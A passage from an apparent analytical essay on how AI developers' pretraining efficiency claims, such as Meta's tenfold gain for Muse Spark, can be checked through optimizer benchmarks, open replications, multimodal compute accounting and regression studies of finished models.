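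A third group, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), reached a different ranking in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. MARS and AdEMAMix, a variant of AdamW with a longer memory of past updates, did best at the largest model size. MARS did well with large batches but badly with small ones. A version of Muon did best in the shortest small-batch runs but not in longer ones. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with their own ranking to batch size, which partly reflects hardware. They needed batches large enough to keep 128 of Google's TPU chips in use, while Semenov's group apparently used between one and eight Nvidia H100s.

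These speed-ups do not necessarily save time. In *Dion3*, Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Muon's optimizer step took 26 times as long as AdamW's for a 7-billion-parameter model on four chips, and they reduced this to 4 times. These ratios exclude the time spent processing the text, which usually takes up most of each training step. By their operation count, Muon needs about 123,000 FLOP per parameter per step for a square matrix 4,096 wide. Processing a batch of 4 million tokens takes 24 million FLOP per parameter by the 6ND rule, so Muon adds only 0.5% more arithmetic. With a batch of 400,000 tokens it adds 5%, enough to cancel about half of a 1.1-fold gain. Moving pieces of each matrix between chips causes further delay that a FLOP count does not include.

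Meta lists optimization among its changes for Muse Spark. On this evidence, a better optimizer can explain only a small part of a tenfold gain if both recipes were well tuned. But if Llama 4's settings were poor, fixing them could have contributed a factor of 2 or more, and Meta could honestly have included that in the total. A competitor with a well-tuned recipe would gain nothing from the same fix.

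### What open projects have confirmed

Optimizer benchmarks use models much smaller than commercial ones. Fully open projects, which publish their data and code as well as their weights, have applied the same approach to larger models.

The smallest of these experiments are public speedruns, contests to train a model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. One track of the modded-nanogpt speedrun fixes the model and data and counts training steps. Wen and colleagues report in their Hyperball paper that AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach a loss of about 3.28 and Muon took 3,325, a ratio of 1.7. This is above the limit of 1.4 in the 2025 benchmark, but the AdamW entry was a single run and the Muon entry was tuned, so an undertuned baseline may have inflated the ratio. Tuned entries differ much less. The best, a relative of Soap combined with Hyperball, took 3,125 steps, 6% fewer than Muon. Anyone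 can inspect the logs and submit a better baseline, which is an advantage over a developer's announcement. However, the runs are short, and Semenov and colleagues warn that methods that win speedruns can fall behind in longer training.

The Allen Institute for AI tested architecture fairly at a larger scale with Olmo Hybrid. Measured on web text, the model trained about 1.5 times as efficiently as Olmo 3, which confirms that architecture alone can give a useful gain, though one far below tenfold.

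Marin has gone furthest in registering predictions before training. Its Delphi series starts at a training budget of 3 × 10^18 FLOP and includes the accurate forecast at 10^23 FLOP described earlier. According to marin-community, the largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The project has released the checkpoints, the data behind every graph and software that rebuilds the exact training mixture, so another team could retrain any of the smaller models and check for mistakes.

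The team then repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model of 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, again at 10^23 FLOP. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team registered a forecast loss of 2.252 about a month before the run ended, and that the forecast was too high because the model reached a lower loss.

These forecasts test the curve for one recipe, but testing a multiplier would require forecasts for two recipes and a large run with each. At 10^22 FLOP, the two runs would use a fifth as much compute as Delphi's largest run, so an open project could do this. The result would be better evidence about extrapolated multipliers than any developer has published.

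Small experiments can miss problems, as Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model shows. According to Marin's retrospective, the recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters mostly transferred, but the loss became unstable between steps 70,000 and 80,000 and the team had to intervene. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes two more faults found late in training: test material had leaked in through a stored math dataset, and a weak shuffling method had shifted the training loss. The team fixed both and repeated the final stage. The finished model beat Olmo 2 32B on 32 of 42 tasks, which shows that the recipe is competitive. The comparison doesn't give an efficiency multiplier, because the two models differ in data, training length and much else.

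Such disclosures are rare in company announcements. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* also lists individual experiments with their conclusions and the questions the team left open, so readers can see some of the attempts behind a successful recipe.

### Compute is a smaller obstacle than secrecy

Pretraining innovations have often taken little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 that were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Delphi's largest run used 2,500 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute to develop, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and don't need a full training run to validate.

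Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. This suggests that compute caps and export controls would do little to slow the invention of better methods. It also means university researchers could afford to repeat many of the original experiments.

The catalog leaves out failed attempts, most of the later work that tested each idea at scale, and everything that closed companies developed and kept secret. The missing large-scale tests are especially important given Gundlach and colleagues' results, because a small experiment may be enough to invent a method but not to show its value. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

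Open projects can already complete a single pretraining run at the scale of Llama 4 Maverick. The 535-billion-parameter model that Marin finished pretraining in November took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, slightly more than Maverick. The largest commercial runs probably used at least 40 times as much compute, and open projects cannot repeat a run of their maximum size for every variant they want to compare.

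For Meta's claim, though, the unpublished recipe is a bigger obstacle than the scale of training. An outside team could match Maverick's training compute but could not reproduce the model, because Meta has not released the training data or the larger model used to help train Maverick. The team also could not use the Muse Spark recipe at any size without the data and training settings. Outsiders could learn the architecture from weights released later, but not how Meta selected its data or what the optimizer did.

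Data is the hardest part to replace with a public substitute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of web datasets in which most older datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while the team behind a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. A substitute dataset could therefore change the result by as much as the multiplier being tested. If an outside team rebuilt Muse Spark's recipe with public data and found a threefold gain, Meta could reply that the rest of the gain it claimed came from its own data, and nobody outside the company could disprove that.

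## Experiments on models trained with images, audio and video

The retraining experiments described so far tested models on text, but Muse Spark and Kimi K3 also take images as input. A multimodal recipe can save a lot of compute on one kind of data and little or none on another, so it can have a different multiplier for each, and combining these into one figure requires choosing weights. The tokens and compute behind the figure are also harder to count.

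### Counting images and sound

The number of tokens in an image depends on how the model divides it. Most models cut an image into square patches and turn each patch, or each small group of patches, into one token. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 448 by 448 pixels became 1,024 tokens. The Xiaomi models described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) use patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merge every four patches into one token, so the same image becomes 196 tokens.

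Token counts for audio can differ even more. MiMo-V2.6 encodes each second of audio as 500 discrete codes, then packs them into 6.25 inputs for its main network. Xiaomi trained the audio tokenizer on 20 million hours of audio, which is 36 trillion tokens counted as codes or 0.45 trillion counted as inputs. The 6ND rule requires the count of inputs, since N is the size of the main network.

Token counts are easy to misread. For example, Xiaomi reports 48 trillion tokens for MiMo-V2.5, a multimodal model with 15 billion active parameters, and 27 trillion for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 42 billion. The 48 trillion include a first training stage that used only text. Xiaomi doesn't break down the totals by stage for these two models, but *MiMo-V2.6* does for their successors, which have the same numbers of active parameters. In the second stage, called "omni", the models also learn from images, video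 and audio.

| Model | Active parameters | Text stage | Omni stage | Text-stage compute (FLOP) | Omni-stage compute (FLOP) | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 15 billion | 26 trillion tokens | 22 trillion tokens | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 27 trillion tokens | 3 trillion tokens | 6.8 × 10^24 | 0.8 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |

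The compute figures follow the 6ND rule and leave out a later "mid-training" stage. Flash was trained on 60% more tokens than Pro but with 43% less compute. Its text stage was about as long as Pro's, and nearly all the extra tokens come from the omni stage. The higher total is therefore not evidence that Flash's recipe needs more data to learn language.

### Compute spent on the vision encoder

Many multimodal models have a vision encoder, a separate network that processes image patches before the main network, or backbone, receives them. A 6ND estimate based on the backbone's active parameters omits the encoder's compute. MiMo-V2.6's encoder has 681 million parameters and processes four patches for every image token that reaches the backbone. The encoder adds about 18% to the compute per image token in Flash and about 6% in Pro.

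Developers also often pretrain the encoder separately or download one that somebody else trained. Xiaomi pretrained its own on more than 4 trillion image tokens, which takes at least 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of Flash's total. Leaving out this compute hardly matters for a large model, but it can exceed the compute of the small runs from which developers calculate a multiplier. According to Brown and colleagues, Google's widely used SigLIP 2 encoder trained on about 10 trillion image tokens. For an encoder of 0.4 billion parameters, that takes about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 1% of the compute used for Llama 4 Maverick but 24 times that of a run of 10^21 FLOP.

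Whether to count the compute used to train the encoder depends on the question being asked. A company that downloads a finished encoder uses no compute to train it, and one that reuses its own can divide the training compute among many models. But if the new recipe uses an encoder that was trained for longer than the old recipe's, and the developer counts only the main run, some of the reported saving is compute that was moved to encoder training.

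### One recipe, several multipliers

Suppose a new recipe needs a tenth of the old recipe's compute to reach a given text loss, and half the old recipe's compute to reach a given image loss. Assume both losses follow a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. At equal compute, the new recipe's text loss is then 10.9% lower and its image loss 3.4% lower. If text and images contribute equally to a combined loss, that loss is 7.1% lower, which corresponds to a compute multiplier of 4.4.

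The table shows how the headline figure changes with the weight given to text. The middle column weights text by its share of the old recipe's combined loss, and the last column by its share of the old recipe's compute. For the last column, the developer cuts text compute by a factor of 10 and image compute by a factor of 2, then compares the new total with the old one. This calculation assumes that the model learns text and images independently.

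| Weight on text | Multiplier from combined loss | Multiplier from separate compute budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 70% | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 2.2 |

For the same recipe, a developer could also report a figure of 10 by measuring only text, or 2 by requiring the new model to match the old one on both with a single cut in compute.

A plain average of the losses is still a choice of weights, because the modality with the higher loss counts for more. If the old text loss is 2 and the old image loss is 1, text has two-thirds of the weight and the multiplier is 5.8. An average can also hide a decline in one modality. If the new recipe needed twice as much compute as the old one on images, instead of half as much, equal weights would still give a multiplier of 2.1.

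Measured losses also fall at different rates for different types of data. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) covers 457 models trained from scratch on mixtures of text, captioned images and web pages that combine text with images. For models without a vision encoder, the fitted exponents for how loss falls with training compute were 0.042 for text, 0.046 for the mixed pages and 0.061 for captions. With these exponents, a 5% lower loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of 3.4 on text but 2.3 on captions.

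### What a vision encoder contributes

Brown and colleagues at Meta and New York University made the most careful accounting of this compute. They compared recipes at equal "lifetime compute", the total for every stage that produces the model, including any separate pretraining of the encoder. They trained every part from scratch on the same text and images, with backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters and compute budgets of up to 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. They gave each model the same instruction tuning, which they did not count, and averaged its scores on 16 tests of visual question answering. They tested language separately.

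Their first experiment compared an encoder trained jointly with the backbone to encoders pretrained in four other ways. With a 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and a total of 1.04 × 10^22 FLOP, the jointly trained encoder scored 49.0 on the visual tests, and the pretrained ones scored 47.2 to 49.3. Language scores differed by at most half a point. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone and a smaller budget, the joint encoder scored 51.2, against 46.5 to 48.1 for three pretrained ones. Part of that lead arises because the budget included encoder pretraining, which took 27% of it.

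The team then excluded encoder pretraining from its compute count and increased it from 1.4 × 10^21 to 9.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The encoder became better at recognizing objects, but the finished model's visual score fell slightly, from 43.2 to 41.6. A model with a jointly trained encoder and the same multimodal training scored 43.5. With the longest encoder pretraining, counting only the multimodal stage would have understated total compute by a factor of 4.3. However, these encoders had been pretrained only on the images used in the later training, so a downloaded encoder trained on much more data could still help.

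Removing the encoder did more harm, lowering the score on the visual tests from 44.4 to 39.0 with 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP and the smaller backbone. Scores for reading text and charts fell most, from 38.2 to 25.2. Adding the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters to the shared backbone did not help, as those variants scored 38.6 to 38.8 on the visual tests. Reserving the same number of parameters for image tokens inside the backbone's first eight layers raised the score to 45.0. The model therefore needs some parameters dedicated to vision, but they do not have to form a separate encoder.

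Curves fitted across the range of model sizes express this difference as a compute multiplier. For backbones of 1.7 billion parameters or more, a model without dedicated vision parameters needs 2.6 to 3.1 times as much compute as a model with them to reach the same visual score. The two need about the same compute to reach the same text loss, so a multiplier calculated from text alone would not show the difference.

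Even lifetime compute excludes the compute used by the separate 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the captions for multimodal training. This omission does not bias the comparison between recipes, because all of them used the same captions. It could matter a great deal if a developer compared a new recipe that uses machine-written captions with an old one that does not.

### The dispute over early fusion

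Shukor and colleagues, by contrast, had found no advantage in using an encoder. They compared early fusion, in which image patches go almost directly into the network that processes text, with late fusion, in which an encoder processes them first. The scaling exponents for loss were nearly identical, at 0.0492 for early fusion and 0.0494 for late fusion, and early fusion did slightly better in small models. After fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter early-fusion model scored 47.6 on visual questions, compared with 46.8 for the late-fusion model.

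Brown and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the encoder's learning rate. Shukor's team had tried only rates of a tenth of the backbone's or less. When Brown's team cut the rate to a hundredth of the backbone's in a model of about a billion parameters, the visual score of the model with an encoder fell from 32.9 to 28.8, just below the 29.1 of the model without one. This resembles the AdamW optimizer case, where an undertuned baseline accounted for most of the reported gains. The evidence is indirect because Brown's team tested the setting in its own models and did not rerun Shukor's.

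The choice of measure also mattered. Shukor and colleagues fitted their curves to the average loss on text, captions and pages that mix text and images, although the text loss does not depend on images. In one pair of Brown's models, the averaged loss was the same with and without an encoder, but scores on visual tests differed by 4.8 points. A developer using the averaged loss would report a multiplier of 1, while the visual tests suggest about 3.

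In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues at Tencent (2026) found that the gap may close with scale. They compared mixture-of-experts models of 11 sizes, with and without a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder. On text, the two designs needed almost the same compute. On multimodal data, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute as those with one at the largest budget fitted, but their loss fell faster as compute increased. The fitted curves cross at about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^22 if the developer over-trains both models fivefold.

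Brown's largest runs used more compute than either figure, and the encoder was still ahead, by 54.6 to 49.1. Two differences between the studies explain some of the apparent conflict. Brown's training images were all captioned pictures, and the Tencent curves predict a much later crossing for captions than for science problems or charts. Brown's encoders also grew with the backbone, while the Tencent encoder stayed the same size.

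The Tencent comparison also depends on what counts as compute. The team mainly counted the backbone's operations. If its encoder had 0.4 billion parameters, pretraining the encoder would have taken the 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP estimated above, about four times the compute at the predicted crossing. Counting all of it would put the models without an encoder ahead at every compute budget tested.

Image resolution can change the result too. Brown's team took a model without an encoder and replaced its simple patch conversion with four small layers, which compressed images of 640 by 640 pixels into 256 tokens. This model and one with an encoder both scored 40.2, but the encoder received images of 224 by 224 pixels. The model without an encoder therefore received about eight times as many pixels, although the token counts were equal.

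### How text and image data affect each other

When compute is fixed, training on images leaves less of it for text. Brown's team compared multimodal models, which drew 30% of their training sequences from captioned images, with models trained only on text. With the same number of text tokens, the multimodal models scored 0.1 to 0.6 points lower on language tests, on average. With the same compute, they scored 0.5 to 3.9 points lower. Interpolating between the published scores suggests that the multimodal models needed 1.5 to 2 times as much compute to match the text-only models on language. Most of this extra compute is needed because images replace some of the text, not because training on images harms language performance.

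Other work finds that text and images can help each other in training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the complexity of the data largely determines whether modalities reinforce one another or compete. It also finds more benefit when text and images share attention layers but have their own feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot reports that reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved scores on two text benchmarks, though that gain came after pretraining.

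The order of the training data can matter as much as the mix. When Brown's team held the number of captioned images fixed at 10% of the examples but introduced them a quarter of the way through training, the visual score fell from 42.5 to 35.0. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* calls this "vision laziness", meaning that a model introduced to images late relies on what it has learned from text. Enough image data can largely make up for the delay. In another of Brown's experiments, a model trained only on text for the first three-quarters of its training, then on a mixture with 30% captioned images, scored 48.6, against 49.3 for one trained on images from the start.

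The best division of compute between parameters and tokens may also differ by modality. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) concludes that vision needs significantly more data than language. The Tencent team found that, in multimodal training without an encoder, the optimal model size grows faster with compute than it does for text. With 100 times more compute, it grows about 14-fold for multimodal data and 7-fold for text. The studies trained different kinds of model, so neither result refutes the other. A run can be compute-optimal for text but over-trained or under-trained for images, so a developer that calls its comparison "compute-optimal" needs to specify which loss it means.

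### What Meta and Moonshot disclose

Neither Meta nor Kimi has published the proportions of text, images and other data used to pretrain its model, or specified in its launch post which modality its efficiency figures are based on.

Moonshot's efficiency factor of 2.5 for Kimi K3 most likely describes text. *Kimi K2* describes a language model, while K3 has built-in vision, so there is no K2 image score for K3 to match with less compute. If Moonshot's small K3 models also trained on images, the rest of the recipe must have improved by more than a factor of 2.5 on text to make up for the text that the images displaced. If displacing text had the same effect as in Brown's experiments, the improvement would be a factor of between 3.8 and 5, although K3's mixture may be quite different. If the small models trained only on text, the figure does not cover vision. Uncounted compute for training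 the image encoder is a smaller concern because, according to Brown and colleagues, Moonshot trained K3's encoder from scratch together with the backbone.

Meta's baseline, Maverick, accepts images, so Meta could have measured efficiency on both text and images. The factor of ten it reports could come from text alone, in which case the gain on images might be much smaller or larger. It could also come from a loss that combines the two. With equal weights and the assumptions of the earlier example, the combined multiplier would be 10 for a recipe ten times as efficient on both text and images, and also for one 58 times as efficient on text and twice as efficient on images.

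## Statistics across finished models

Developers keep most of their recipes secret, but they publish benchmark scores for nearly every model they release. Researchers can combine those scores with release dates and estimates of training compute to track efficiency across hundreds of models without retraining any of them. The resulting trend provides a baseline for judging Meta's tenfold gain. But a finished model's score reflects everything its developer did to it, not just pretraining.

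### How a regression turns scores into compute

A researcher fits an equation that predicts a model's score from its training compute and release date. If newer models score higher than older ones trained with the same compute, the researcher attributes the difference to better methods. To convert that difference into a compute multiplier, the researcher divides it by the score gain from ten times more compute, then raises 10 to that power. For example, if ten times more compute adds 0.8 points and newer models score 0.4 points higher at equal compute, the multiplier is 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2.

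Anything that raises scores without adding to the recorded compute therefore counts as efficiency. The multiplier is also very sensitive when extra compute has little effect on scores. If ten times more compute added only 0.4 points in this example, the multiplier would be 10.

### The trend from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of 231 language models on standard text collections and started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. They then replaced its parameters N and tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication, Y:

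N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y0))

If a newer model reaches the loss that the formula predicts for an older model twice its size, its effective size is twice its real size. Compute is proportional to model size N times training data D, so effective compute grows at a rate of a + b, the sum of the growth rates of effective size and effective data. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8 to 6.3).

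This estimate uses loss, so it reflects pretraining more directly than any estimate from benchmark scores, though it cannot separate better data from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in loss to larger compute budgets. Their often-quoted total gain of 22,000-fold comes from extending the trend from 2014 to 2023. They caution that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and the retraining experiments described earlier suggest that most of the total applies only at large scale.

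### A study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers have efficient methods that their competitors lack. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and left out reasoning models, because their data did not record the compute used in answering. The score was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices, adjusted for guessing. They converted each score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and fitted

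log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, and the developer term is the same for all models from one company. The remainder is the part of an individual model's result that the other terms don't account for.

Models from the last period, which began in July 2024, scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first period, which ended in September 2023. This gives a multiplier of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

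That figure is less solid than it looks. The middle period already has a value of 0.702, so the whole gain arrived in one step around the end of 2023, and the regression finds no shared progress after it. The study also reports coefficients for smaller groups of models, and these give very different multipliers:

| Sample | Models | Effect of tenfold compute | Shared gain, first to last period | Multiplier |
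|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| Ten major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

The gains in the second and third rows are not statistically significant. The 51 is large mainly because extra compute had less effect on the scores of large models.

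Llama 2 70B was the best model of the first period, scoring 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 was the best of the last, scoring 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. These shares depend on the baseline from which compute is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both figures with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, but a baseline of 10^22 FLOP would give 52% and 81%.

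The change between the two models does not have this problem. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta 0.3, while the remainder specific to each model subtracted 1.3. By this measure, more compute was enough to explain the improvement.

However, OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute. The study uses an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 40 times the level that the largest runs had probably passed by the start of 2026. With a tenth of that compute and the same coefficients, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. GPT-4.5 would also be 2.5 times as efficient as the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its date, rather than about a quarter as efficient. The regression therefore cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's withdrawn claim of a tenfold gain over GPT-4. When the researchers repeated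 their analysis without the 16 models that relied on estimates from the same website, compute remained the main source of frontier progress.

Developers differ most in the efficiency of their smaller models. Efficiency multipliers relative to a group of small developers range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

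These figures do not describe pretraining recipes, because they also reflect differences in fine-tuning. The leaderboard that supplied most of the data lists many fine-tuned versions of the same models, and 211 base models account for 770 of its entries. When two versions of one base model score differently, the regression treats the gap as a difference in compute efficiency, although both versions came from the same pretraining run. DeepSeek's low rank is another reason for caution, since the company is known for coming close to OpenAI's performance with a fraction of the training compute.

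### The dispute over catch-up

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat a score that some model has already reached. In January 2023, Google's Flan UL2 passed 15% on MMLU-Pro with about 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with a fiftieth of that. (Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking and distilling a larger model, whose compute is not in the count.)

To estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls each year, researchers list the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fit a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used this method and found reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. An informal estimate for 2023 to 2025, based on a different index of benchmark scores, found a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold. Both medians and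 the weighted average are far above the 2.7-fold yearly reduction estimated from loss.

Critics of the informal estimate objected to the models at the start of the lines. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were the first in the data to reach certain scores, and many researchers believe that their developers used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. Suppose the first model to reach a score uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP when the best available recipe needs only 10^26, and a year later another model reaches the same score with 10^25. The line would show 40-fold progress even though the best recipe improved only tenfold.

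Removing the two models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold, so they are not the main reason the estimate is so high. The spread is a bigger problem, because the rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The lines also leave out closed models whose compute is unknown. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, which would make the slope less steep.

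The critics' underlying point was that a single rate cannot describe both catching up with an inefficient model and catching up with an efficient one. Meta's claim has the same ambiguity because its baseline, Maverick, was probably inefficient for its time.

### What else raises a finished model's score

Distillation can raise scores with very little recorded compute. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into a smaller one. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, far less than its pretraining. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size scored 94.3% on the MATH benchmark and 62.1% on the science test GPQA, compared with 97.3% and 71.5% for R1. Measured in pretraining compute, distillation saved several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the saving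 across many benchmarks is several-fold.

Reasoning training also greatly raises scores, and the resulting models use extra compute on every answer, which training FLOP counts don't include.

A developer can also prepare a model for the kind of question in a benchmark, for example by adding exam-style questions to its pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024) consider this legitimate, unlike leaking the test questions, but show that it distorts comparisons. They tested 56 base models with up to 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

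The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. This improved the older models greatly and the newer ones only a little, which erased the newer models' lead on both tests. The apparent progress in performance per unit of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the team fine-tuned only the older models and recreated a lead much like the one the newer models had. In the second, it reformatted two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no lead when they picked the most likely completion, as these benchmarks usually require, but had a large one when the same questions used MMLU's format of lettered answers. Leaked questions would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models had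 mostly become better at multiple choice.

Some evidence of progress remains after the correction. On MMLU-Pro, the correction reduced the newer models' lead by only 19%, perhaps because most of the practice questions had four answer choices instead of ten. Over-training also hides some improvement in recipes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute. The two sets of coefficients discussed earlier imply that the smaller model used 2 to 5.5 times the compute needed for its loss, so its recipe was probably better by a similar factor.

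Training on the test task may explain part of the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro. The gain appears at the end of 2023, just when developers began to report adding instruction data to pretraining. If such training explains 19% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier falls to about 5. A more thorough correction could lower it further.

For reasoning models, Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a correction that needs no separate practice set. They first teach the model the format through reinforcement learning on a single solved example. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding the answer it gives most often. The reported scores of fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model averaged 27 points above the base model's,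 but the gap nearly vanished after every model had the same preparation.

Training on the benchmark could itself inflate scores, so Wang and Heckel also trained models on half of one benchmark and tested them on the other half. The results were almost the same. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead after the correction. This suggests that a strong teacher can add real ability, while many other published gains come from familiarity with the task. The main experiments used small models that already specialized in mathematics, so they provide little evidence about the much longer reinforcement learning behind commercial models.

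### Does a better base model make a better reasoning model?

A pretraining gain matters to users only if it remains after post-training. Magic tested this with a short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting directly from its base models. It evaluated the models on 400 private competition problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens of reasoning. The table shows the results alongside each base model's loss on written math solutions. The DeepSeek and Nvidia scores are for those companies' own post-trained models.

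| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Base model's loss on math solutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, larger run | 1.63 × 10^24 | 0.587 | 72% |
| Nemotron 3 | 6.60 × 10^24 | 0.619 | 27% |
| Magic, smaller run | 1.58 × 10^23 | 0.647 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10^24 | 0.678 | 65% |

Among models trained with Magic's own recipe, the base model with lower loss became much better at solving problems. This pattern does not hold across companies. The base model of Nvidia's Nemotron has a lower loss than DeepSeek's, but the finished model solves fewer than half as many problems as DeepSeek's. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker.

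The experiment did not hold reinforcement learning constant. Magic plots reinforcement learning compute as a share of each model's pretraining compute, so at the same share its larger model received ten times as much as its smaller one. Magic presumes that the other companies used far more than it did. Its larger model outscored V4 Pro with a sixth of the pretraining compute, although a 7-point difference on 400 problems is only about twice its standard error. This is good evidence that the pretraining gain persists after reinforcement learning, but it supports a multiplier of about 6 on this test rather than the 127 that Magic calculated from loss. A cleaner experiment would apply the same reinforcement learning, with the same compute, to Magic's base model and to the public base models from DeepSeek and Nvidia.

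In its October announcement of Muse Wonder, Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not, varying how long each model could reason. Both models improved on the untargeted tasks as they reasoned for longer. When the two models scored equally on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones, which Meta attributes to its "larger, stronger base models".

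This comparison partly addresses the problem of training on the test task, because a model tuned narrowly to its targets should not gain an extra advantage on other tasks. But Meta changed the size of the base model along with its strength, did not show that post-training was otherwise the same, and chose which tasks to count as unfamiliar. The result fits the view that better pretraining carries over to new tasks, but a stronger base model does not necessarily come from a more efficient recipe.

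### A tenfold gain against the yearly trend

The table compares the developers' claims with the statistical estimates. The range for Mertens and colleagues covers the four samples listed earlier.

| Estimate or claim | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, measured by loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Finished models on MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | 3.5 (1.4 to 11) |
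| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Catch-up on a benchmark index | About 10 (2 to 400) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | About 2.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark | Over 10 |

Meta's figure is typical of catch-up, which can be much faster than the average trend because a company can adopt what others already know. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, released months earlier. This gap doesn't show that the best training recipes improve tenfold every few months.

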